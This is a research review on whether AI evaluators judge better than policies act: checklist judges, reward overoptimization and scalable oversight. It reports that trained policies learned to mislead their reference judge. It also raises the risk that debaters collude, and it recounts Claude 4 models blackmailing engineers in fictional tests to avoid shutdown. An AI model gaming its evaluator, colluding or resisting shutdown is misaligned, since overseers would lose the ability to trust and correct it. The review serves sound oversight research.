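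A program does the checking in this example, which makes judging look easier than it is for a language model. Language models are unreliable at checking things like how often a letter appears, so the system described in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) also writes a small program for any requirement that a program can check exactly.

### When one requirement depends on another

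Some instructions don't split into independent checks. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to describe a painting in English if it contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise. If the painting is the "Mona Lisa", both the writer and the judge have to decide whether it contains an animal before they can tell which language is correct. If both get this wrong, the judge will approve a description in the wrong language. When one condition is nested inside another, an early mistake can lead the judge to check the wrong requirements.

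Conflicting instructions cause a different problem, because the judge has to work out which requirements apply before checking them. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, which take priority over the user's) asks for exactly one sentence in double quotation marks. The user then asks for at least two sentences in single quotation marks. Each requirement is easy to check, but GPT-5-mini and GLM-4.6 both preferred the answer that obeyed the user.

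Model judges often make mistakes when requirements conflict. On instructions from a benchmark with many such conflicts, 14 of 16 judges did worse than chance at ranking whole answers. The models that write the answers make the same kind of mistake. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment with conflicting constraints in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed the constraint that had priority 20.3% of the time and GPT-4o did so 47.0% of the time.

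### How well judges rank answers

IF-RewardBench contains 842 instructions with an average of 5.4 constraints each. Some of the instructions come from real use or existing benchmarks, and a language model wrote others. For each instruction, one of 16 language models wrote eight answers. Where the original benchmark had scripts for checking constraints, these marked whether each answer met each constraint, and annotators marked the rest.

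Wen and colleagues count one answer as better than another only if it meets every constraint that the other meets and at least one more. This rule avoids having to decide whether exceeding a word limit is worse than using the wrong tone. Judges ranked the answers by one of three methods. They used a checklist to mark each constraint as met or not and scored the answer by the share it met, compared whole answers in pairs, or gave each answer a single score. Kendall's τ measures how closely a judge's ranking agrees with the annotators'. It is 1 if the rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

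With a checklist, the best judge was Gemini-3-Pro, with a τ of 0.609, compared with 0.755 for people who had not helped build the test. The worst was Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.089. The best of the reward models that scored or compared whole answers reached only 0.133. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Judges were much better at recognizing that an answer met a constraint than at noticing that it broke one. In Wen and colleagues' test, Gemini-3-Pro had an F1 score of 0.909 on constraints that were met and 0.681 on violations, while Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.801 and 0.151. The score on violations is the better measure of skill, because the answers met 74.6% of their constraints. A judge that approved everything would therefore score about 0.85 on met constraints if F1 was calculated over all the constraints together.

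Overall, the language models that tried both methods ranked answers better with a checklist. But the result changes when the test includes only instructions given in a single message, with no earlier conversation or system prompt:

| Judge | All instructions, checklist | All instructions, whole answers | Single message, checklist | Single message, whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 | 0.561 | 0.589 |
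| GPT-5-mini | 0.519 | 0.456 | 0.523 | 0.521 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.270 | 0.429 | 0.359 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.288 | 0.359 | 0.397 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.285 | 0.129 | 0.244 | 0.189 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.238 | 0.054 | 0.202 | 0.098 |

On single messages, the checklist helped weaker judges but gave three of the four strongest judges in the table little or no benefit. It helped them mainly when requirements were spread over a conversation or a system prompt. People had corrected every checklist, removing requirements that no longer applied and adding missing ones, so much of the benefit for strong judges may come from being told which requirements apply. A judge would normally have to work that out itself.

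The checklist also did not clearly help models choose one answer out of eight. Twelve language models used both methods on 300 new instructions, and eight of them chose better answers when they compared whole answers. The answers GPT-5-mini chose met 85.7% of their constraints when it compared whole answers and 83.8% when it used a checklist. Checklist scores produce more ties, and Wen and colleagues averaged the quality of the tied answers, which may explain part of this difference.

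Judges did better on constraints about numbers and formats than on those about style or playing a role in a given situation. They also did better on single constraints and simple lists of constraints than on sequences of tasks or conditional instructions. Their rankings became less accurate as instructions gained constraints and when stronger models wrote the answers.

These results can't show whether the models judge better than they write. Four of the judges also wrote answers for the benchmark, but Wen and colleagues don't report how often each one met the constraints, and different models answered different instructions. The overall figure of 74.6% doesn't fairly measure writing either, because the benchmark leaves out answers that were neither better nor worse than any other answer to the same instruction. For example, if all eight answers to an instruction were perfect, the benchmark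 included none of them.

Figures from other benchmarks are also hard to compare. *The Compliance Gap* reports a best success rate below 30% on AgentIF, while *Instruction Capacity* gives the AdvancedIF judge an F1 of 0.723 on individual criteria. The two benchmarks use different instructions, and the AgentIF figure measures success on instructions with many constraints, while the AdvancedIF figure measures verdicts on one criterion at a time.

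*ComplexIF* (2026) would be a good starting point for a matched test. It spreads constraints over several conversation turns, controls the difficulty, and keeps only tasks that a strong model has solved. A program checks half of the benchmark, and a model judge checks the other half. Researchers could ask the same models to both write and judge answers, using pairs of constraints kept out of training.

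### Splitting an instruction into a checklist

The system in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* writes its own checklists without human correction. Given answers of varying quality to an instruction, a language model lists the ways they could fail as yes-or-no questions. For each question, a judge model, Qwen2.5-72B, scores an answer 25 times from 0 to 100, and the system averages the scores. If a program can check the requirement, its result counts equally with the judge's. The system then ranks pairs of answers by their weighted average over the checklist and uses these pairs to train a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, with DPO.

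The researchers also used the same judge with a nearly identical prompt but no checklist. Training on its scores made the smaller model worse at following instructions, while training with the checklist made it better:

| Training | IFEval (mostly format) | InFoBench (mostly open-ended) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Judge without checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| Judge with checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 |
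| ArmoRM, an ordinary reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 |

Besides splitting the instruction, the checklist version of the judge had the checking programs, and every checklist included a general requirement to answer the request directly. The programs are unlikely to explain the whole difference in results, since it was larger on InFoBench, where fewer requirements suit a program. However, ArmoRM did nearly as well on InFoBench without splitting the instruction. The experiment measured the trained policy, so it doesn't show how accurate the judge's verdicts were.

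If a requirement is missing from the checklist, the judge won't check it, even if it would have noticed the violation when given the full instruction. In a manual review of 50 instructions, the researchers rated this method's checklists at 82% for comprehensiveness, compared with 74% for checklists written from the instruction alone.

The judge's prompt matters too. According to *Instruction Capacity*, the judge used by the benchmark FollowBench agreed with experts in 88% of cases. Agreement was 9 points lower when the prompt left out the description of how constraints had been added to the instruction, and only 67% when the prompt asked about overall quality. Part of the drop to 67% comes from asking the judge a different question, since an answer can be well written and still break a constraint.

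Yes-or-no questions also fit some constraints badly. An answer meant to sound like the elderly Churchill may do so only in places. *MCJudgeBench* (2026) therefore tests whether judges can correctly label each constraint as met, partly met or not met. It also tests whether their verdicts stay the same when the answers change in ways that shouldn't matter.

### Judges trained on a fixed set of questions

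Training a judge doesn't ensure that it will work on new questions. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three language models to choose the correct one of two answers to competition mathematics problems. They then tested the judges on new answers to both the training questions and new questions of the same kind.

Each model was trained in three ways, on answers from either weaker or stronger models, which gave 18 comparisons. In 17 of them, the judge was 2.1 to 10.2 points less accurate on new questions. The largest judge, with 24 billion parameters, lost the most accuracy under each training method. Judges trained on answers from weaker models also lost 0.9 to 6.2 points when they assessed answers from stronger ones.

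These results are a reason for caution about deploying trained judges, but they don't isolate the effect of new combinations. A judge that has seen a question before may remember the answer, which would help it reject a wrong one without checking the reasoning. The unseen questions came from the same collection, and Singh and colleagues did not control which skills each one combined. They also didn't train a policy on the same questions, and its performance might have dropped as much on the unseen ones.

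### Which object has which attribute?

For images, the corresponding test is whether a judge can distinguish a red cup beside a green book from a green cup beside a red book. Both images contain the same objects and colours, so a judge that only detects which ones are present will accept both. Models that match images with text were known for this weakness, and often failed to distinguish captions such as "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog", which differ only in word order. Weng and Huang cite tests of this kind by Thrush and colleagues (2022) and Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023).

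Newer vision-language models do much better, though they still make many mistakes. In one of Weng and Huang's tests, models saw pairs of similar video clips, each with a caption that was wrong for the other clip. Three models chose the right caption for both clips 56% to 64% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Model judges can also improve generated images by choosing among several attempts. Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers*, tested this on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether images match short descriptions. They compared three verifiers built on the same small language model. The standard verifier looks at the finished image, another receives a compressed version of it, and a third reads the image generator's internal representations. Each had the same amount of time, so the faster ones could choose among more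 images:

| GenEval category | No selection | Standard, best of 6 | Compressed image, best of 11 | Internal representations, best of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 88.1% | 93.9% | 90.5% | 96.0% |
| Counting | 56.0% | 68.2% | 59.3% | 67.3% |
| Colour | 87.6% | 88.7% | 89.8% | 89.1% |
| Position | 54.1% | 69.8% | 58.4% | 70.4% |
| Attributes of two objects | 47.8% | 64.2% | 49.0% | 64.6% |

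The standard verifier produced its largest gains in position and in matching attributes to objects, the two categories that depend most on combining parts correctly. The verifier with the compressed image did best on colour but hardly improved attribute matching. It could apparently recognize a colour but not reliably connect it to the right object. Bucciarelli and colleagues suggest that the compressed version preserves visual detail better than meaning.

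Even with the best verifier, more than a third of the chosen images in the last category were wrong. The experiment doesn't show how often at least one of the 15 images was right, so we can't tell whether the generator failed to produce a correct image or the verifier failed to choose one. The verifiers were also trained to predict the labels that GenEval's own scoring program gave to other images, with examples from every category. The results therefore don't show how they would handle combinations missing from their training.

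A verifier can also guide a generator while it is still producing an image. Gao, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search*, used this method on simple GenEval descriptions and raised accuracy on images of two objects from 48% to 81%. Without the trained generator, a verifier-guided search through possible images produced the right single object 79% of the time but the right two objects only 32%. The search may have been too short to find both objects, so this drop doesn't directly measure the verifier's judgment.

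In *Look Back to Move Forward*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) split each description into separate questions and gave the answers to an agent that could edit the image. On GenEval2, a harder benchmark, the score rose from 65.2 to 97.2 for attributes and from 58.1 to 92.5 for position. Actions remained difficult, although their score rose from 22.1 to 53.9. The verifier that guided the agent also calculated these scores, so part of the increase may come from edits that passed the verifier without matching the description. On the original GenEval, where the result is more independent of the verifier, the overall score rose from 74.0 to 98.4.

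### Is it judging or decomposing that helps?

An experiment by Weng and Huang shows how much a judge can depend on someone else to work out the combined effect of several events. Models usually failed to choose the right account of their videos of shuffled cups and changing switches when they answered immediately. The researchers then replaced the video with a written list of the events, such as which cups changed places, but the four models still got both videos in a pair right only 10% to 12.5% of the time. When the researchers instead supplied the position of the object or switches after every event, all four models got every pair right.

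The models could therefore compare an account with a finished sequence of positions, but they could not work out that sequence from the individual events without writing out their reasoning. Judging an account from the events still required them to combine those events, which was the hard part.

Written reasoning gives a judge a way to do this work, but it doesn't always help. A judge can miss one part, reason carefully from the rest and still reach the wrong verdict. On Weng and Huang's ordinary videos, written reasoning made two of the four models about 23 points less accurate at rejecting claims that an event never happened. In 396 of the 440 wrong answers reviewed from one model, the model had concluded that the event never happened.

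Policies can also work through a list of requirements, as Wang and colleagues' image agent does. But correcting one part of an image may spoil another, as when an edit that fixes the number of cups changes their colours. The researchers gave the agent two more image calls on each of 200 unfinished attempts. Its average final score was 50.2 when it always had to edit the latest image and 55.2 when it could return to any earlier one.

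A judge doesn't face this problem, because checking the colour of a cup can't change the number of cups. This gives the judge an advantage over the policy when the requirements are independent and the list of them is correct. Most of the other benefits in these experiments come from splitting the task into parts, which a policy can also do. When the requirements depend on one another, the judge has to combine them too, and its advantage may disappear.

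## Does the evaluator's advantage survive when a policy is trained against it?

An evaluator's advantage often shrinks and can disappear when a policy trains on its scores, because training moves the policy towards outputs that the evaluator overrates. The problem may be worse for new combinations of instructions, although no study appears to have tested this directly.

On a fixed test set, an evaluator's error counts only as often as the cases that trigger it appear. Suppose an evaluator for "go to the red key" makes only one mistake, accepting positions in front of a blue key. If such positions make up 1% of the failures in the test set, the evaluator rejects the other 99%. But if the blue key is easier to reach, a policy trained on this evaluator's reward may learn to go there every time. The evaluator then accepts all of the policy's failures, although it hasn't changed.

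### Picking the best of several answers

Selection favours overrated answers even when the policy doesn't train. In the simplest case, the evaluator's score S and the true quality Q of the policy's answers are jointly normal, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is r. Quality then consists of a part that the score predicts and a part that it doesn't:

Q = rS + √(1 − r²) Z

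Here Z is also standard normal and is independent of the score. The policy writes N independent answers, and the evaluator picks the one with the highest score. Because this choice depends only on the scores, Z still averages zero for the chosen answer, and so

E[Q of the chosen answer] = r × E[highest of N scores]

The last term is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, which is about 1.77 when N is 16. An evaluator with a correlation of 0.5 therefore improves quality by about 0.88 standard deviations over a single answer. The chosen answer's score averages 1.77, so treating the score as a measure of quality would double the apparent improvement.

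Reddy and Karmakar (2026) prove a result in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* which implies that an evaluator with a correlation of 0.5 needs nearly 3,000 answers to match a perfect evaluator with 16. But in their model, choosing among more answers never makes the outcome worse.

The formula doesn't closely match results from real evaluators. In one of Reddy and Karmakar's tests on small artificial programs, an evaluator with a correlation of about 0.50 picked programs that were only 32% as good as the best of 4,096. Language-model judges of real Python code had a correlation of about 0.12, yet their choices were 74% as good as the best of 32. Choosing at random from 32 fairly good programs would have achieved part of that 74%.

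### Why true quality can fall

The formula assumes that the answers come from a fixed distribution and that score relates to quality in the same way even at the highest scores. Training breaks the first assumption, because each update makes highly scored outputs more common. It can break the second by producing outputs unlike any the evaluator learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the evaluator's training data, it may learn to reward length. A policy can then keep lengthening its answers well past the point where extra length helps.

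Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the decline that results from optimizing a policy against a learned reward model. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimized policies against the smaller models. The gold model's scores for the policies rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. The models are now old, but later studies still copy the design.

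The researchers described the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from where they started. For picking the best of n answers and for reinforcement learning, respectively, the formulas are

R = d(α − βd) and R = d(α − β log d)

α reflects the initial benefit of optimization and β the damage that builds up. Under the first formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Larger reward models had a smaller β. A larger policy had less to gain from the reward model, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

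Normally distributed noise can't explain the fall, as the derivation above shows. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to outputs outside the reward model's training distribution.

True quality can fall even when no policy is trained against the evaluator. In Reddy and Karmakar's smallest test, the true quality of the program the evaluator picked peaked when it had about 512 programs to choose from and was lower with 2,048. In a richer set of programs, quality levelled off instead.

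### False acceptances on new combinations

If unfamiliar outputs cause the fall in quality, an evaluator may wrongly accept more attempts at held-out combinations, and training may then reinforce those attempts. Testing this inference would require training policies against the same evaluator on both trained and held-out combinations, then comparing how far the evaluator's score exceeds the true success rate on each.

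Some findings make the inference plausible. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that the best predictor of which judge error a policy exploits first is how often the policy already produces the flawed response, multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. Exploitation occurred only on hard prompts. The instruction "go to the red key" may well be hard for a policy that hasn't seen it before, and the policy may often stop at the wrong key. An evaluator that ignores colour will reward that mistake. Similarly, in Liang and colleagues' laboratory, RoboReward gave high scores to a robot that had picked up the wrong object.

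The closest test, by Huang, Liu and colleagues in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), used instructions with several steps. They studied rewards based on a vision-language model's measure of similarity between an instruction and a recording of the agent. For "pick up a tool, then fix a machine", such a reward may be high as soon as the agent has the tool. The researchers joined pairs of instructions and their matching recordings, then removed one part or swapped the order. The reward models still gave high scores to many of the resulting mismatches.

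On a grid-world task with a sequence of instructions, agents trained with two of these reward models scored 12.4 and 19.4, worse than the 24.9 scored without any learned reward. A bonus for exploring unfamiliar states, which involves no language, raised the score to 55.5. The reward models had trouble with the grid world's abstract shapes and missed real successes, so misjudged combinations explain only part of the low scores. The test also did not withhold particular combinations from training.

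Huang and colleagues then compared the two kinds of error using artificial rewards. Adding small rewards in the wrong places did more harm than leaving out some of the rewards an agent had earned.

AGILE seems to contradict this. Its reward model had a false-positive rate of 20% to 50% during the first 20 million steps, yet the policy learned faster than one trained by the same basic method on the true reward. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that the early mistakes acted as a curriculum, rewarding the policy for partial progress before it could complete an instruction. AGILE's reward model also kept learning from the policy's latest states, so the policy could not exploit a mistake for long. The reward models in Huang and colleagues' experiments stayed fixed while the agent trained.

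More recent experiments show that fixed rewards can still fail completely. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a simulated robot trained on a nut-assembly task, with a vision-language model's judgments as its reward. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

A policy may also drop any requirement that the evaluator doesn't check. *LIFT* (2026) describes a language model trained with a programmed checker that tested constraints on wording and format but not whether the response answered the question. The median response shrank from 114 words to 18, and by the end of training, 38% of responses had fewer than 30 words and still scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Because the checker was programmed, this gap in the reward wasn't a failure to generalize, but a learned evaluator that overlooks half of the instructions in a new combination would create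 the same incentive.

Training against a learned evaluator can also improve how well a policy combines requirements. *DRM* (2026) trained an image generator against a reward model trained only on human preferences. On GenEval, which scores images by a separate method, accuracy rose from 50% to 80% for counting and from 52% to 70% for matching attributes to objects. These gains show that the policy learned more than how to get higher scores from its evaluator, but the test did not separate familiar combinations from new ones.

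### Judges that reason before scoring

A more careful judge might be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026), using a design based on Gao and colleagues'. Their reference judge, the large language model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to general instructions on a scale from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

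Ordinary judges learned to give a score immediately. Reasoning judges learned to write out their reasoning before scoring, first by imitating the reference judge's reasoning and then through reinforcement learning. Three language models with four to eight billion parameters were then trained for up to 1,200 steps on the smaller judges' scores. The reference judge scored these models' answers to 1,000 new instructions.

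With every ordinary judge, the policies eventually did worse according to the reference judge, even though most reached the top score from the judge that trained them. Larger judges delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak. Agreement with the reference judge on a fixed test set, where 100 is perfect, did not predict which judges would have this problem:

| Judge used for training | Agreement on the fixed test | Reference judge's final view of the policies |
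|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 14B | 87.8 | Poor |
| Ordinary, 14B, with written criteria | 89.7 | Poor |
| Reasoning, 4B | 85.9 | Good |
| Reasoning, 8B | 89.3 | Good |
| Reasoning, 4B, without imitation | 85.1 | Poor |
| Reasoning, 8B, without imitation | 86.0 | Poor |

The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the reference judge slightly less than the large ordinary judge did, but the reference judge rated policies trained with the reasoning judge much higher. Policies trained with judges that wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning declined more than those trained with judges that wrote about 200.

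However, when Liu and colleagues read these policies' outputs, they found that the policies had earned their good ratings by learning to mislead the reference judge. Rewriting the judge's instructions to target the problem did not fix it. The outputs also misled GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training, when it judged a public benchmark. An eight-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6% in creative writing on that benchmark, close to the 92.4% scored by OpenAI's much stronger o3.

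A weaker policy can therefore still learn to exploit a stronger judge. The reasoning judges had also learned from the reference judge, so they may have shared its weaknesses. If so, a policy that exploited one could exploit the other. Scores from the reference judge rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, so a shorter experiment could have missed the problem.

### Retraining the evaluator on the policy's outputs

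The most direct remedy is to retrain the evaluator on the policy's current outputs, correcting the evaluator's mistakes. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that in reinforcement learning, dividing the same total amount of optimization into k rounds and training a new reward model for each raises the final gold score by βd log k. This repairs damage from unfamiliar outputs, but optimization still favors outputs whose scores are inflated by noise.

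Reddy and Karmakar tested retraining on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that wrote short Python programs. The evaluator was a simple statistical model that scored features of the code without running it. In two versions of the experiment, the researchers retrained it every 25 steps on 10% of the policy's recent programs, labelled either by a language-model judge or by running the programs' tests:

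| Source of the reward | Final score from the reward | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator, never retrained | 0.615 | 0.063 |
| Evaluator retrained on a judge's labels | 0.530 | 0.288 |
| Evaluator retrained on test results | 0.528 | 0.397 |
| Test results for every program | 0.460 | 0.460 |

Without retraining, the true score rose to 0.617 and then collapsed. With a tenth of the programs checked, the policy achieved most of what it could with full checking. Labels from the judge helped less, since they were off by 0.32 on average. These figures come from one run of each version with a deliberately weak evaluator. Even the policy trained on the real tests finished well below its peak of 0.687, so errors in the evaluator don't account for every decline.

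It is less clear which outputs developers should check. On artificial programs, 300 labels for programs the evaluator picked improved it more than 3,000 labels for random programs. On real Python problems, labels for outputs the evaluator picked did slightly worse than the same number of labels for random outputs. Checking the policy's attempts at new combinations would at least expose mistakes such as stopping at the blue key, but no one appears to have measured how many checks this would take.

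Retraining an evaluator without reliable labels can also teach it to reject correct outcomes. AGILE faced this risk once its policy improved, and Żołna and colleagues found that the same problem significantly impedes adversarial imitation learning.

### Several evaluators and stricter acceptance

Combining evaluators helps when they make different mistakes. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, giving more weight to reliable verifiers selected better answers than simply averaging all the verifiers' scores (by 17.1%) or majority voting (by 13.5%). The experiment used the verifiers only to select answers, not to train a policy.

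Mistakes that evaluators share matter more when a policy is trained against those evaluators. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that ensembles of reward models reduce exploitation without eliminating it, partly because their members make the same errors. Evaluators trained on the same instructions are missing the same combinations from their training data, so their errors may overlap most on those combinations, where a second evaluator would be most useful.

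Asking one judge repeatedly has a similar limit. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computer screens, describes a system that accepts an attempt only if the judge approves it on each of several queries, which greatly reduces false acceptances. A judge that accepts the blue key at random half the time would accept it five times in five independent queries only about 3% of the time, but a judge that ignores colour would accept it every time.

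Developers can also require more confidence from a single evaluator, though stricter rules reject more genuine successes. *VLAW* (2026) counted a robot's attempt as a success only when the evaluator gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which sharply reduced false acceptances among 40 hand-labelled attempts. Huang and colleagues combined a strict threshold with a smaller reward for any instruction that their model reported as complete suspiciously often. In the grid world, this raised the weaker reward model's score from 12.4 to 37.5. Adding the exploration bonus raised it to 57.7, barely above the 55.5 achieved with the bonus alone.

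### Limiting how far the policy moves

Developers can stop training early or penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, such a penalty worked like early stopping and did not produce a better policy at any given distance from the starting point. Liu and colleagues found that the penalty did not prevent the decline with ordinary judges.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe distance depends on the evaluator's training data. In their model, the improvement in true quality is at most

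σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of quality among answers, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p measures how well data about some prompts apply to others. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), further optimization risks exploiting the evaluator's errors. In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable quality grew with M much as the formula predicts.

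Comparisons about familiar combinations probably apply less well to new ones, which would lower p and reduce the safe distance. The formula suggests a modest loss, since with 300,000 comparisons, reducing p from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the data's limit on improvement by about 11%. But the model treats the quality of each answer as independent, so it leaves out systematic mistakes such as ignoring colour. Aouad and colleagues also did not vary p in their experiments. Developers would have to find the safe stopping point by checking real outcomes, and a point chosen on familiar combinations could be too late for new ones.

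## Which assumptions of scalable oversight does this evidence support?

The evidence supports the assumption that judging a task is often easier than doing it, at least when an evaluator can check each requirement separately. There is much less support for three other assumptions of scalable oversight: that a learned evaluator generalizes to new instruction combinations, that it stays reliable when a policy trains against it, and that its advantage over policies lasts as they improve.

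An evaluator can satisfy some of the four assumptions and fail others, though researchers often treat them as one. For example, a success classifier might be almost perfect at judging "go to the red ball" but no better than chance on "go to the red key". Another might judge both well until a policy learns to exploit it.

### Recursive reward modeling

Leike and colleagues assume that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". They note exceptions such as yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer takes about as much knowledge as giving one. They expect the assumption to hold for these questions too if the user also asks for an explanation, since explanations are typically easier to check than to produce.

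Some outcomes are too hard for anyone to judge unaided, such as a long stretch of machine code or the effects of a new gene on an ecosystem. Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modeling for these cases. A person first trains an agent, A₁, with a reward model based on the person's feedback. A₁ then helps the person judge the work of a second agent, A₂, and this better-informed feedback trains A₂'s reward model. A₂ helps to train A₃, and so on. To train an agent that writes fantasy novels, for example, the person could use assistants with narrower tasks than writing a novel, such as summarizing the plot, checking the grammar and describing how the characters develop.

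Leike and colleagues compare the method to formulas in logic. Ordinary reward modeling resembles ∃x φ(x), because the agent must find some behaviour x that passes the user's test φ. With an assistant, the problem becomes ∃x ∀y φ(x, y). If x is a program, y could be any input that might break it. The user can't try every input, but an assistant can search for one that makes the program fail, which the user can then check.

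Besides easy evaluation, the method requires that the assistants' tasks cover everything that matters, because the new agent may sacrifice whatever they leave out. Leike and colleagues also leave open whether mistakes accumulate from one agent to the next. Each assistant learns from a reward model, so a failure on new combinations at one stage could affect every later stage.

### What other oversight methods assume

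In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. The method assumes that a judge who doesn't know the answer can still recognize the better argument, and that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) warns that advanced debaters might collude, and that some positions may be easier to argue for whether or not they are true. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) states a related assumption for a judge with two AI advisers. When the advisers agree, the judge almost always accepts their answer. If both misread the same unfamiliar combination of instructions, the judge will probably approve the mistake.

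Weak-to-strong generalization trains a stronger model on labels from a weaker one, in the hope that the stronger model learns the intended task and not the weaker model's mistakes. The weaker model can be wrong fairly often, as long as its mistakes are hard to learn, for example because they are random and have no pattern. But an evaluator that always ignores colour in new combinations makes a consistent mistake, which a stronger model could easily learn.

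Training an evaluator on easy tasks relies on the assumption that it will still work on tasks too hard for people to label. Sun and colleagues found that evaluators transferred usefully to harder tasks in mathematics and programming, but the policies also transferred well.

### Is judging easier than doing the same task?

The assumption that checking work is easier than producing it is the best supported of the four. Complexity theory supports it for problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, and experiments support it for recognizing facts and ranking summaries. Jason Wei gives an example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Building a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, but people can quickly check whether it works.

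In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), John Wentworth disputes the view, which he attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that verification is generally easy. Wentworth argues that most goods in his house have flaws he would notice only after careful research. Manufacturers have little reason to fix these flaws because buyers don't notice them. He expects the same problem when people delegate alignment research to AI, since they won't know which parts to check.

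Checking can be hard even after a failure. In another of Wentworth's examples, 100 workers each make one part of a product, which fails if any part is faulty. When it fails, a worker may be unable to tell whether their own part was the cause. Wentworth is especially sceptical of schemes that delegate recursively, because they repeat this difficulty at every level.

Verification can be harder than generation, as in the halting problem. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine whether any given program stops. Defenders of easy verification reply that a supervisor can reject a program that doesn't clearly stop and ask for a simpler one or a proof.

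Rejecting unclear work protects a supervisor only when the supervisor notices that it is unclear. A reply to Wentworth's post distinguishes work that a reviewer can't assess, and can therefore send back, from work that the reviewer wrongly believes is correct. The second kind is more dangerous, though according to the reply it is probably rare when the reviewer is good.

AI assistance could reduce that danger. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike argues that it is much easier for a person to confirm a bug that another model has pointed out than to find it unaided. But confirming one bug doesn't show that the program has no others. The plan in Leike's later essay, *Alignment is not solved*, has the same difficulty. It relies on AI systems to do alignment research at a human level, and people would still need to be able to tell whether that research was sound.

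Wei's example and Wentworth's differ in whether the supervisor knows what to look for. Wen and colleagues' experiments with model judges support both views. Human-corrected checklists helped judges, but the judges often failed when they first had to work out which of several conflicting requirements applied.

### Does the evaluator extend to new combinations?

Only tests that withhold the same instruction combinations from the evaluator and the policy directly test the assumption that evaluators generalize better than the policies they supervise. Few such tests exist, and their results are mixed. In grid worlds, the choice of network affected generalization more than whether the network served as an evaluator or a policy. Re-optimization and selection experiments are weaker evidence because they show only that an evaluator can be useful on new tasks.

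Researchers also debate the broader question of whether a system's alignment with people's values generalizes further than its capabilities. Those who think it does argue that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people value, and developers can often turn it into a reward model by adding one small layer. When uncertain, an evaluator can also reject an outcome to be safe, while a policy still has to act. This caution becomes a problem on new combinations if the evaluator rejects every attempt, because the policy then has nothing to learn from.

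Critics argue that an AI system gets corrective feedback from the world on its capabilities but not on its values. If it miscalculates the load on a bridge, the bridge will fail in simulation, and it can look for the error. If it has learned to value flattery along with kindness, it will see no comparable failure by its own standards. Some critics also cite human evolution, which selected people for reproduction but produced capable people who use contraception. Steven Byrnes's review *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* presents this evolutionary argument and then argues that the analogy is not a great one.

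The two sides are partly discussing different things. An evaluator needs to recognize which outcomes people want, while an aligned policy also has to act on that knowledge. A language model could therefore judge honesty well and still lie.

Anthropic's experiments suggest that how far alignment generalizes depends heavily on what the training teaches. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' safety training was chat without tools, and it did not prevent misbehaviour when the models could use tools.

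Training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of good behaviour in about 10,000 scenarios much like the tests reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the model's ethical reasoning, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the model advised a user facing a dilemma worked as well as the largest set of test-like scenarios, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on these conversations also did better on a separate, broader assessment.

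Kutasov and colleagues got worse results when they chose training responses with Anthropic's preference model, a reward model trained on people's preferences, than when they used a prompted model judge. They think the preference model, like Claude itself, had a poor sense of appropriate behaviour in this unfamiliar setting. If so, the evaluator and the policy shared a weakness that neither could correct in the other.

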